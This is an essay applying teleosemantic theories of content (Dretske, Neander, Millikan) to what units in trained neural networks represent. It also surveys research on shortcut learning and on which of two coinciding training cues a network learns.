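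Boghossian's reading of the theory in terms of possible worlds suggests a way to break the tie. The content is red only if there is a possible situation in which only red things activate the unit, and that situation is closer to the actual one than any in which other things activate it and red things don't. In the two-pathway unit, we can reach each rival situation by removing one connection. Comparing the sizes of the weights doesn't settle which situation is closer, because those sizes depend on how the signals are scaled. If the colour connection has a weight of 3 and the shape connection has a weight of 1, removing the shape connection is the smaller change, which favours red. If we then make the shape signal ten times weaker and its weight ten times larger, the unit responds to every image exactly as before, but removing the colour connection is now the smaller change, which favours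 square.

There are two ways to interpret the result. *Covariance II* explains that, on Fodor's view, a concept is disjunctive if its causes are on a par. On this reading the unit means "red or square", so its activation is correct for both red circles and blue squares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if both the look and the sound of a dog can cause a state, and neither connection is fundamental, Fodor's conditions give the state no meaning. By the same reasoning, the two-pathway unit would have no content. But Fodor offered the conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so a unit that fails them could still represent red for some other reason.

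## What training selected the feature for

Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error. A state can't indicate something that isn't there, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to perform it, just as a heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood. Philosophers call theories that tie content to function teleosemantic.

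Most of these theories use an etiological account of function, on which an item's function depends on its history. In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander defined an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of that type did that caused natural selection to favour them. Hearts make a thumping sound, but the sound didn't help our ancestors survive, so making it isn't a function of the heart. The definition doesn't refer to anyone's purposes, and it allows an organ to have a function it can't perform. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin can still have the function of secreting it.

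Suppose learning or evolution preserved the state H because it helped people deal with horses. Then H is an error when a cow causes it at night, however reliably that cow would cause it in that light. The same account excludes foxes from the content of a student's "dog" symbol, even if a fox would have triggered the symbol just before training ended. Only responses that actually helped to preserve the symbol count towards its content, and the student met no foxes during training.

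### Gradient descent as selection

Training, like evolution, keeps what works. It usually adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat as a form of artificial selection. On their view, a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss.

The comparison with natural selection isn't exact. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary at random, and a variant has to exist and succeed before it spreads. Gradient descent usually works on a single network and calculates which small change would help before making it. However, teleosemantic theories never depended on populations alone. Dretske's 1986 theory relies on conditioning, which happens within one animal's lifetime, and other versions allow functions to come from learning more generally. The theories require that an item is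 there, or is the way it is, because of its useful effects. The weights of a trained network meet this requirement reasonably well, since each update depends on the activations and errors that the network actually produced.

Training then gives a standard for judging when the classifier's unit is wrong. Suppose a fault in the image file makes the unit active on a blue circle. Training shaped the unit to be active on red squares and inactive on blue circles, so this activation is an error. But it is an error whether the unit represents red, square, both or either, so the example doesn't help to choose between these four candidates.

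### Frogs, flies and small dark things

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are often flies. Suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's world all flies are small, dark and moving, and that nothing else is. An internal state triggers the tongue, and evolution preserved the mechanism because it fed frogs. Fodor objects that we can describe its function equally well as detecting flies or small, dark, moving things. If a frog then snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet, it has made a mistake under the first description but not the second. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) repeats this objection before adapting ideas from teleosemantics to AI systems.

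The objection depends on the difference between selecting something and selecting for something. If a process selects frogs that catch flies, and flies are the only small dark things around, it also selects frogs that catch small dark things. But "selected for catching flies" doesn't imply "selected for catching small dark things", even when the two coincide. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that the difference lies in what would have happened in other circumstances, for example if most of the small dark things had been pellets. A theory that explains content by selection needs facts about what was selected for, and Fodor doubts that natural selection supplies them.

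He contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions, and if we appealed to a selector that did, we would be explaining content with something that already has content.

A network's engineers may have intended the classifier to sort blocks by shape. That intention gives a standard for judging the whole classifier, but it is hard to see how it could give one for the unit. The engineers may not know that the unit exists, and gradient descent would have made exactly the same updates if they had wanted to sort by colour.

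One reply to Fodor is that selection for a property is causal and needs no mind. *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes a 1984 passage in which Elliott Sober says that there is selection for a property when having it causes success in survival and reproduction. Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are also the same colour, the toy selects balls of that colour, but it selects them for their size, because their size lets them through. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini answered that the toy's structure determines which property the balls are selected for, and that natural selection has no comparable structure.

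Every step of training is a known computation, so there is a structure to examine, but the question of which property caused success can still have more than one correct answer. Neander's example is a population of antelopes in which selection favoured a changed form of haemoglobin. The change increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health and chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. In the frog's case, the fly's size, darkness and movement trigger the tongue, and its nutrients keep the frog alive. Both sets of properties contributed to selection, and they would have done so even if some small dark things hadn't been food. Sober's causal test therefore rules out properties that didn't contribute to success, but it doesn't always leave just one.

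### Neander on what the system responds to

Neander's solution is to look at what triggers the state. Sensory systems have what she calls response functions: a visual system may have the function of going into a certain state in response to red. She offers two main conditions, along with a requirement about similarity that doesn't affect this example. A sensory state R in a system S represents C if:

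1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C;
2. where selection also favoured S for producing R in response to something nearer in the causal chain, such as light reflected from C, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value. It would respond the same way to a pellet of the right size that moved in the right way. Selection can't have favoured the frog for a sensitivity that no ancestral frog had, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. This holds even if such things and flies always coincide, because the visual system responds only to whether something is small, dark and moving.

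A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore hasn't misperceived it. But a state with this function would still misrepresent if something large and looming produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

The unit's function in the classifier depends on the connections that training built. Suppose only a colour pathway feeds the unit. The unit then lowered the loss on red squares by detecting their colour. Although it only ever helped on red squares, training cannot have favoured it for telling them from red circles, because the pathway carries no information about shape. The unit therefore represents red, and its activation on a red circle is correct.

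The training history also excludes some of the unit's responses from what it represents. Suppose the unit's random starting weights made it respond to diagonal stripes as well, and no training image contained any. The response to stripes never affected the loss, so training neither selected for it nor removed it. By Neander's conditions, the unit doesn't represent stripes, so it is in error when a striped blue circle activates it. A list of everything that activates the trained unit would not show which responses training selected for.

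Neander's account doesn't always determine the unit's content when both pathways matter. If the unit needs a colour signal and a shape signal together, training favoured it for responding to the combination, and its content is "red and square". If either signal is enough and training strengthened both connections because each lowered the loss, condition 1 is true of red and of square. Condition 2 excludes neither, since responding to colour wasn't a means of responding to shape. The conditions are then compatible with the unit representing "red or square" and with it having two contents.

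Even with a single pathway, "red" may be too narrow. Digital images usually store colour as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow has high red and green values. A unit that responds only to the red values can't distinguish a red square from a yellow one, so by Neander's principle, training can't have favoured it for distinguishing them. Its content would be closer to "high in red", which includes yellow and white, although anyone who saw only the training images would call it a red detector.

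A unit might also switch during training from responding to colour early on, when most of the improvement takes place, to responding to shape by the end. Similarly, penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but penguins' flippers no longer have that function, so some etiological theories count only recent selection. Applied to the unit, these theories would favour shape. But if the loss is already close to zero when the unit switches, there is little recent selection to count.

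Neander's conditions are about causes, and this matters for the classifier. Some philosophers prefer a version in which a state represents whatever it has the function of *covarying* with. On that version, cells in a toad's visual system represent both "worm-shaped" and "prey", because they have the function of covarying with both. A defender can accept this, since the two contents may explain different things about the toad. For the classifier, though, this version allows all four candidates again, because the unit covaried with each of them equally well whenever it lowered the loss.

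### Millikan on what the user of the signal needs

Ruth Millikan looks instead at what makes the response useful. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the slap represents danger at that place and time. More exactly, the consumer's response helped to preserve consumers of that kind on some past occasions, and the signal represents whatever signals had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to help in the usual way.

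The frog's visual system is the producer of a state, and the mechanism that moves its tongue is the consumer. The mechanism's function is to feed the frog, which it does in the usual way only when food is there. So the state represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. *Darwin and Disjunction* gives a related reply to Fodor, arguing that only some descriptions of a state present it as the solution to a problem of selection, and that branches of biology such as foraging theory depend on choosing the right ones. For the frog, the right description is catching food, because catching small dark things solves its problem only if they are food.

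Many other conditions had to hold for ancestral frogs to benefit, such as gravity and enough oxygen in the air. Some of Millikan's interpreters exclude these from the content of the frog's state because they also hold when the state is absent. The same restriction would exclude image size from the content of the classifier's unit, since every image is the same size. But it would not separate red from square, because both are present when the unit is active and absent when it isn't.

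Another objection is that the theory makes contents too specific. Catching a fly didn't help a frog if the fly was infected or a crow was nearby, so perhaps the frog's state represents "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the system that produces the state would need to be sensitive to signals carrying this information, and there aren't any.

Whether the classifier's later layers needed the input to be red or square depends on where the labels came from. The function of these layers is to produce an output that matches the label, and when they succeeded with the unit active, the label was 1. If the person who labelled the images followed the rule "squares are 1", a high output was right for each red square because it was square. Millikan's theory then supports the reading that the unit represents square, even if only a colour pathway feeds it. On that reading, the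 unit's activation on a red circle is an error, whereas on Neander's theory it is correct.

The labeller's rule can settle whether training selected the unit for colour or for shape, although the engineers' wishes could not, because the rule produced the labels that training used. The rule need not involve anyone's intentions, since a machine that counts corners could have assigned the same labels. But sometimes there is no such rule, as when someone downloads one folder of red squares and another of blue circles and uses the folders as labels. Colour and shape then match the labels only because they match the folders. The later layers needed the unit to be active on images from the first folder, and nothing in that history shows whether training selected it for red or for square.

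It may seem absurd that a unit could represent square while responding only to colour. Paul Pietroski raised the same worry with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a pleasant internal state that red things trigger. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, and so avoid the predators, called snorf, that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps kimu away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run towards it, and a kimu might not even recognise a snorf. Millikan accepts the conclusion and replies that we must distinguish the properties a state represents from those that cause it.

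Neander and others argue that her kind of content fits the science of perception better, because vision scientists explain how animals detect surface properties before anything deeper. Similarly, an interpretability researcher tracing how an image produces an output needs to know that the unit responds to colour, and calling it a square detector would hide that. Millikan's kind of content is more useful for explaining why the classifier misclassifies red circles. If the labels were about shape, the network has used colour as a substitute for shape.

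### Objects and their images

Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. Where they live, this takes them down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. Dretske used this case to ask what the magnets have the function of indicating. If it is water with little oxygen, the bar magnet causes an error, but if it is only the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets are still working properly.

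The magnetic field is the nearer property and the lack of oxygen is the more distant one. The bacteria can find oxygen-poor water only by following the field, so whenever selection favoured them for reaching the water, it also favoured them for following the field. Giving them a second method, such as sensing reduced light, wouldn't settle which property their internal state indicates, because the state could then indicate "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the distant property, so that no fixed list of nearer properties would match it. A classifier with frozen weights can't do this, so by that test its units don't represent anything beyond the image. The requirement would also rule out distant contents for innate perception, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it.

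On Millikan's theory, the magnets represent water with little oxygen. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explains that oxygen doesn't move the magnets, but they help the bacterium by getting it away from oxygen. On Neander's conditions, the content is magnetic, because a lack of oxygen doesn't cause the magnets to move. The table compares the two theories on the cases so far. Its entries for the classifier are based on the assumption that only colour feeds the unit and that someone assigned the labels by shape.

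| State | Triggered by (Neander's content) | Useful because of (Millikan's content) |
|---|---|---|
| Frog's visual state | something small, dark and moving | food |
| Kimu's internal state | red | absence of snorf |
| Bacterium's magnets | magnetic north | water with little oxygen |
| Classifier's unit | red | square |

The distance problem is different when the distant thing causes the nearer one. A red block reflects light, a camera records it, and high red values reach the network. Neander's second condition should then favour the block over the pixels, if responding to the pixels was a means of responding to the block. This is plausible for a frog responding to light from a fly, because only the fly feeds it. For an image classifier, whether this holds depends on how the labels were produced.

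Suppose people labelled the images by sight alone. They would have given a computer-drawn red square the same label as a photograph of a red block, so responding to the right pixels lowered the loss whether or not there was a block. Training therefore gives no reason to say that the unit responds to pixels *in order to* respond to blocks. Now suppose a network learns to read medical scans labelled by biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the patient. A smudge on the scanner could produce the same pattern as a tumour, but the biopsy would find nothing and the label would be 0. Responding to the pattern was useful here because it was a way of responding to tumours. Under both Neander's and Millikan's theories, a unit for that pattern can represent tumours, and a smudge that activates it causes an error. This holds even if there were no smudges in training and the pattern coincided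 with tumours on every scan.

A language model receives text, so its connection to the objects the text is about is less direct. During its main training, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the next word in the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) nevertheless argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models have the right historical relations to the world for their internal states to be about it. They think the case is strongest for models that people have trained further by rating their answers. They also argue that adding images isn't enough by itself, which fits the contrast between the two image classifiers. It matters whether success in training depended on the world or only on the input.

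### Word embeddings

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, works out a consumer-based theory for one algorithm in detail. A word embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to stand for a word. An abstract for a talk on the same project, Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, names the algorithm as Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov published in 2013. In one version of Word2Vec, the network takes a word w and predicts which words c occur near it:

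P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ exp(u_k · v_w)

Here v_w is the embedding of w, u_c is a second list of numbers for the possible neighbour c, and the sum covers every word k in the vocabulary. Training adjusts both sets of numbers to give the actual neighbours higher probabilities. The step that turns v_w into predictions is a natural candidate for the consumer.

Mallory concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. They are also what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe a situation and direct a response at once. A beaver's tail slap, for example, might mean both "danger here" and "dive". Embeddings also meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. In a well-known example that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, subtracting "man" from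 "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

On Mallory's account, a direction in the embeddings that might seem to represent whether someone is male or female actually describes the pronouns near their name, because the embedding was useful for predicting neighbouring words. Sex and pronouns largely coincide in text, since men tend to appear near "he" and women near "she". But English writers have traditionally called ships "she" too. If this places the embedding of a ship's name closer to women's names, the embedding accurately describes the contexts in which the name appears, rather than misrepresenting the ship as female.

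Mallory also distinguishes what an embedding represents from what its features represent, so knowing what the whole list of numbers represents is not enough to know what one direction within it represents.

### Whether a single unit has a history of its own

The loss measures the output of the whole network, so training may never have favoured any unit separately. A polysemantic unit that responds to both horses and submarines, for example, lowers the loss only in combination with other units, so perhaps only the combination has a function.

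Natural selection also acts on whole frogs, but biologists still attribute functions to frogs' hearts because they can work out what a heart contributes. Gradient descent is even more detailed in one respect, because it calculates how a small change to each weight alone would affect the loss. But that effect depends on all the other weights. If two units carry the same colour signal and either is enough, removing one leaves the loss unchanged but removing both raises it, so it is more natural to attribute the function to the pair.

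The difficulty is greater for features that aren't neurons. Training adjusts weights, whereas a researcher chooses which direction in the activations to study. An element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a training history, but in a separate model, whose training favoured the element because it helped reconstruct the network's activations accurately with few active elements. On an etiological theory, the element might therefore represent something about the network's activations, while the corresponding direction represents something about the image. The Umeå abstract lists how to individuate vehicles in networks among the debates that proponents of such a theory must address.

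Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more general objection. To explain how a system acquires representations, teleosemantics and its rivals use concepts that apply only if the system is already organised to use representations. At the start of training, the weights are random and the later layers don't yet use the unit's activation for anything in particular, which raises the question of when the unit begins to represent anything. Wu separates this from the question of which property a representation is about. If the objection succeeds, the unit may not represent anything, but the objection gives no reason to think the unit represents red rather than square.

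The best-known objection to etiological theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical replica of Davidson. The replica talks like Davidson and his friends notice no difference, but etiological theories imply that it has no beliefs, because nothing ever selected its parts for anything. Similarly, a random number generator could happen to produce exactly the weights of a trained classifier, though for a million weights of 16 bits each the chance is 1 in 2^16,000,000. The two networks would give the same output for every image, but etiological theories imply that a unit that represents red in the trained network would represent nothing in the random one. In a downloaded copy of the trained network, the unit would still represent red, because the copy's weights are the way they are because of the original's training.

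Neander and Millikan reply that our intuitions about Swampman are no guide to what content is. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but there could be no such thing. Similarly, content may turn out to depend on history even if we can imagine it without one. David Papineau replies that the theory is about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. Others require less history. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's view, on which Swampman has no settled contents at first but can acquire them by learning from feedback. A classifier with frozen weights would never acquire them this way. In the online exchange *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant is willing to ascribe meaning to thoughts that are well explained *as if* something had optimised them to match the world. Another objects that this is no longer teleosemantics, because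 the content doesn't come from a history of optimisation. Some philosophers accept that content doesn't need such a history and define functions without reference to the past.

The same issue arises without a coincidence as unlikely as Swampman. Suppose two engineers train the same design from the same starting weights on the same red squares and blue circles, in the same order. One gets the labels from a machine that measures colour, and the other from a machine that counts corners. The labels are identical, so the trained networks are identical. On Neander's theory, matching units in the two networks have the same content, because the same sensitivities lowered the loss in both. On Millikan's theory, a unit in the first network represents red and the matching unit in the second represents square, and a researcher with only the weights and the images could not tell which was which.

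## Which of two coinciding cues a network learns

On Neander's theory, what a unit represents depends partly on what it is sensitive to. When variables coincide in the training data, the data don't determine which of them the unit becomes sensitive to, so something else in the training procedure must. A unit with two weights can show how this happens.

The unit receives two cues, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On every training example x₁ = s and x₂ = 3s, where s is +1 or −1, and the target output is s. The unit therefore outputs (w₁ + 3w₂)s, and it makes no error whenever

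w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

One equation can't determine two unknowns, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* also uses this fact to illustrate underspecification. The weights (1, 0), which use only the first cue, and (0, ⅓), which use only the second, both have zero loss, as do infinitely many mixtures of the two.

Suppose training uses gradient descent on the squared error ½e², where e = 1 − w₁ − 3w₂. Each step adds ηe to w₁ and 3ηe to w₂, where η is the step size. The second weight changes three times as fast because its input is three times as large. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1:3 until they reach (0.1, 0.3), where the error is zero and the second cue supplies 0.9 of the output. On the crossed input (1, −3), the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it has the same sign as the second cue.

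If the weights start at (1, 0) instead, e is already zero and they never change. The output on the same crossed input is 1, which follows the first cue. Both units have the same training data, learning rule, and zero loss, but they respond to the crossed input in opposite ways.

Training never changes 3w₁ − w₂, because each step adds 3ηe to both 3w₁ and w₂. If the weights start at (a, b), the final output on the crossed input is 0.6(3a − b) − 0.8. The sign of this output therefore matches the first cue only if 3a − b is greater than 4/3, which doesn't happen if both weights start close to zero.

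Which cue the network relies on also depends on the units of measurement and the learning rule. Recording the second cue as s instead of 3s preserves the information, but training from zero then reaches weights of (0.5, 0.5), and the output on the crossed input (1, −1) is 0. With the original cues, a rule that uses only the sign of the gradient, and so moves every weight by the same amount, reaches (0.25, 0.25), and the output on (1, −3) is −0.5. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares learning rules in larger networks by reversing a cue's usual relation to the label, and describes some responses that the rules share and others that depend on the rule.

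The starting weights, the scale of the inputs and the learning rule all contribute to the inductive bias that favours one function over another when both fit the training data.

### Colour, shape and texture

Much of the later work on coinciding cues builds on an experiment in *What shapes feature representations?*, a 2020 paper by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen. They generated images of objects with ten possible shapes, ten colours and ten textures. In each training set, they matched two of these properties perfectly, so that every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, for example, while the third varied independently. Either matched property was enough to predict the label.

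They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then fitted linear probes to read each property from the networks' activations. Comparing the properties this way requires images in which they vary separately.

When two properties coincided, one was always much easier to decode than the other. With colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape was much less so. With shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. The order was the same in ResNet-50. In some layers, the less decodable property was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

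Untrained networks already showed the order colour, shape, texture. Colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. The untrained network thus acts like the factor 3 in the calculation, because it affects how strongly each property reaches the later layers when training begins.

Decoding shows that the activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured use directly. Each input was a list of 32 binary numbers. Half of the list carried an easy cue, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue based on XOR, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input alone is informative. The hard cue matched the label on 90% of examples, and they varied how often the easy cue did. To see how much a network relied on one cue,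 they tested it on data in which the other cue was uninformative.

When the easy cue matched the label on only 80% of examples, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue. A network can therefore rely more on an easy cue even when the hard cue predicts the label better. When the two cues coincide, they predict the label equally well, so the hard cue doesn't have that advantage.

### Testing every combination

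*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examines how networks classify crossed inputs, in which the cues disagree. The images showed simple figures that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation, each with three classes. In training, the four cues always varied together, so each predicted the label perfectly. The test images covered all the other combinations. A network that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% when the experimenters label the test images by that cue, and 33.3% when they label them by any other.

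Colour scored close to 100% in a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, three different designs. The result varied little across ten random initialisations. The ResNet favoured colour less strongly than the other two and also learned some size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the experimenters left colour out of the cues, size became dominant.

A repeat of the test used photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the coinciding cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these cues fully explained how the networks classified the training combinations without error, which suggests that the networks also used some unlabelled property. An interpreter who compares only the labelled cues could miss it.

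To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated how complex each cue is by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn to classify by it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 weren't enough. Their explanation uses an approximate upper bound on the probability that randomly chosen weights will implement a function f:

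P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants, with a > 0. By this bound, complex functions take up exponentially less of the space of possible weights. The argument is indirect, since gradient descent doesn't choose weights uniformly at random and the parameter counts are only a stand-in for K(f). But the order of the counts matches the order in which networks adopted the cues.

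In a counterpart to starting at (1, 0), the same experiments first trained networks on all the combinations, labelled by a less favoured cue such as shape. The team then perturbed the weights and continued training on the coinciding data. After a small perturbation the network kept following shape, but after a large one it ended up following colour. The team also found continuous paths between a colour-following network and an orientation-following one. The loss on the coinciding data stayed near zero along these paths. The line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 is a path of this kind. In the ResNet, however, the switch between cues was usually quick, and colour dominated until close to the orientation end.

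*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an even more lopsided result, which Shah and colleagues found in 2020. They trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. None of the networks used the photograph, and replacing it did not change the output. Larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training made no difference. The 2026 paper nevertheless uses a spectral method, which treats the top-ranked components as the most important features, to find networks that do respond to the photographs. The digit's advantage therefore depends on the method as well as the images.

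### Availability and complexity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each figure indicated the label with 90% reliability. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger figure. When the larger figure was four times as available, the network could favour it even if it was less reliable.

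They also analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Let a be a cue's availability, meaning its scale in the input, and let μ be a quantity that increases with the cue's predictivity. Under several approximations, the network relies more on the cue with the larger product aμ. It therefore always relies more on the more available of two equally predictive cues, and it can rely more on a less predictive cue if that cue is available enough.

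The same analysis finds no availability bias in linear networks. This does not contradict the two-weight calculation, because the analysis measures the effect of rescaling a cue by comparing outputs over the training distribution. In the calculation, rescaling x₂ changes the outputs for crossed inputs but not for any training input. Hermann and colleagues' linear models also trained on noisy cues that sometimes disagreed, so the data helped determine how much weight each cue should have.

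Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total is the number of bits needed to describe a function plus the number needed to describe the labels given that function. As the dataset grows, the second term matters more, so a complex cue that predicts better can eventually give a shorter total description, even though its function takes more bits to describe. They found that networks changed cues in the order this account predicts. If two cues coincide exactly, however, the second term is always the same for both, so on this account more data never gives the complex cue an advantage.

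### Theories of shortcut learning from 2026

Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it is easy to use and predicts the label in training but not in some other setting. Several theoretical papers from 2026 analyse how networks come to learn a shortcut instead of another cue. They allow the cues to disagree on some training examples, so their results describe near-coincidence and may not hold for exact coincidence.

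LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs with d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, a form of XOR, and a third entry x₃ matches the label with probability 1 − λ. A two-layer ReLU network starts from small weights and trains on fresh examples at every step. The main theorem assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so disagreements between x₃ and the label become rarer as d grows. With high probability, the trained network then follows x₃ on almost every input, whether or not x₃ matches the label. Its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) when x₃ matches and at most d^(−C) when it doesn't, for a large constant C. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn XOR in the absence of the shortcut.

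In the proof, after a very short initial phase, the weights for x₃ grow exponentially, while those for XOR receive much smaller updates at first and fall behind. Soon the network classifies nearly all the examples confidently by x₃. Confident, correct answers produce small gradients, so little gradient remains for learning XOR. If the cues coincided exactly, no training examples would favor XOR over x₃.

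The result can be different when λ stays constant as d grows. In simulations with d = 100, the network eventually learned XOR when λ was large enough, but it also kept the shortcut. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others in x₃.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained on clustered data in which most examples contain the shortcut. They break the network's output into components, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures how strongly it is present in the data. (This λᵢ is unrelated to LaBonte and Muthukumar's λ.) For squared error, the remaining error in component i after time t is proportional to

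e^(−ηλᵢt)

Shortcut components have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also have more influence on the output after training converges, because examples vary within each cluster. Penalising overly confident outputs doesn't always remove this extra influence. Lim and colleagues report similar patterns in a two-layer ReLU network and a ResNet-18.

The two-weight unit is a case of this formula in which the cues coincide exactly. The direction (1, 3) has eigenvalue 10, and the direction (3, −1) has eigenvalue 0 because it gives an output of zero on every training input. Since e⁰ = 1, the weights' component along (3, −1), the direction that matters for separating the cues, keeps its initial value however long training runs.

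A classifier can also give a shortcut some weight without following it when the cues disagree. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a linear classifier with two binary cues and a penalty on large weights. If one cue always matches the label and the shortcut's correlation with the label is strictly between 0 and 1, the classifier gives the shortcut positive weight but gives the perfect cue more, so it makes no mistakes on inputs where the two disagree. The theorem excludes a correlation of exactly 1, at which the cues would be interchangeable. The penalty would then give them equal weights, and their contributions would cancel on inputs where they disagree.

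If the first cue is noisy, with correlation γ, the classifier switches to the shortcut once the shortcut's training correlation exceeds γ. Whether this is harmful depends on the test data. In Li's example, γ = 0.55 and the shortcut's training correlation is 0.80. If the shortcut's correlation at test time is 0.70, following it gives an error rate of 15%, compared with 22.5% for following the first cue. If its test correlation is −0.30, following it gives an error rate of 65%. So a network that does well on a test may still be following a shortcut.

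### When a network meets each cue

In the two-weight calculation, a unit that has already learned the first cue keeps it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether early experience has a lasting effect in image classifiers (*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*). They overlaid textures on photographs from ten object classes and varied how often the texture matched the object's class during early training, then continued training on images whose textures strongly predicted the label. The table shows how often networks classified test images by texture when the texture and object indicated different classes.

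| Texture matches object in early training | Before further training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 7% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 56% | 98% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single epoch (one pass through the training data) removed most of the benefit of unreliable textures, and 48 epochs removed all of it. By contrast, the unit that started at (1, 0) never moved. A likely reason is that the unit had zero loss from the start. Park and colleagues' networks hadn't fully learned to recognise the objects (the best group classified only about 31% of the conflicting images correctly), so they still had errors that using texture could reduce.

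The effects of early training lasted longer in a simpler task with handwritten digits, where the network's design also mattered. After one epoch of further training, a small convolutional network got 63% of images whose texture conflicted with the digit right if textures had matched the digits 25% of the time in early training, but only 3% if they had always matched. For a small attention-based network, the figures were 95% and 48%.

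Blurring or otherwise degrading the images did not have the same effect as making the texture unreliable, because networks could still rely on a degraded texture that predicted the label.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The calculation suggests that these choices should matter when both cues have the same scale. If x₁ = x₂ = s and the weights start at (a, b), the final output on the crossed input (1, −1) is a − b, so even a tiny random difference between the starting weights determines which cue the network follows. If the second cue is three times as large, small random differences don't change which cue it follows. This may be why the networks trained by Scimeca and colleagues relied on colour so consistently, while other experiments have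 found large differences between runs.

McCoy, Min and Linzen gave an early demonstration in language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On new examples from the training distribution, accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A model that relied only on shared words would get every such pair wrong. The trained models' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

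*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these 100 models, which found that those using syntax and those relying on word overlap lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

In 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* extended the point to practical systems. It reported that models trained by the same procedure, differing only in their seeds, could rely on different shortcuts. It argued that a mismatch between the training data and the real world could not be the only cause of failures, because these models should then fail in the same way.

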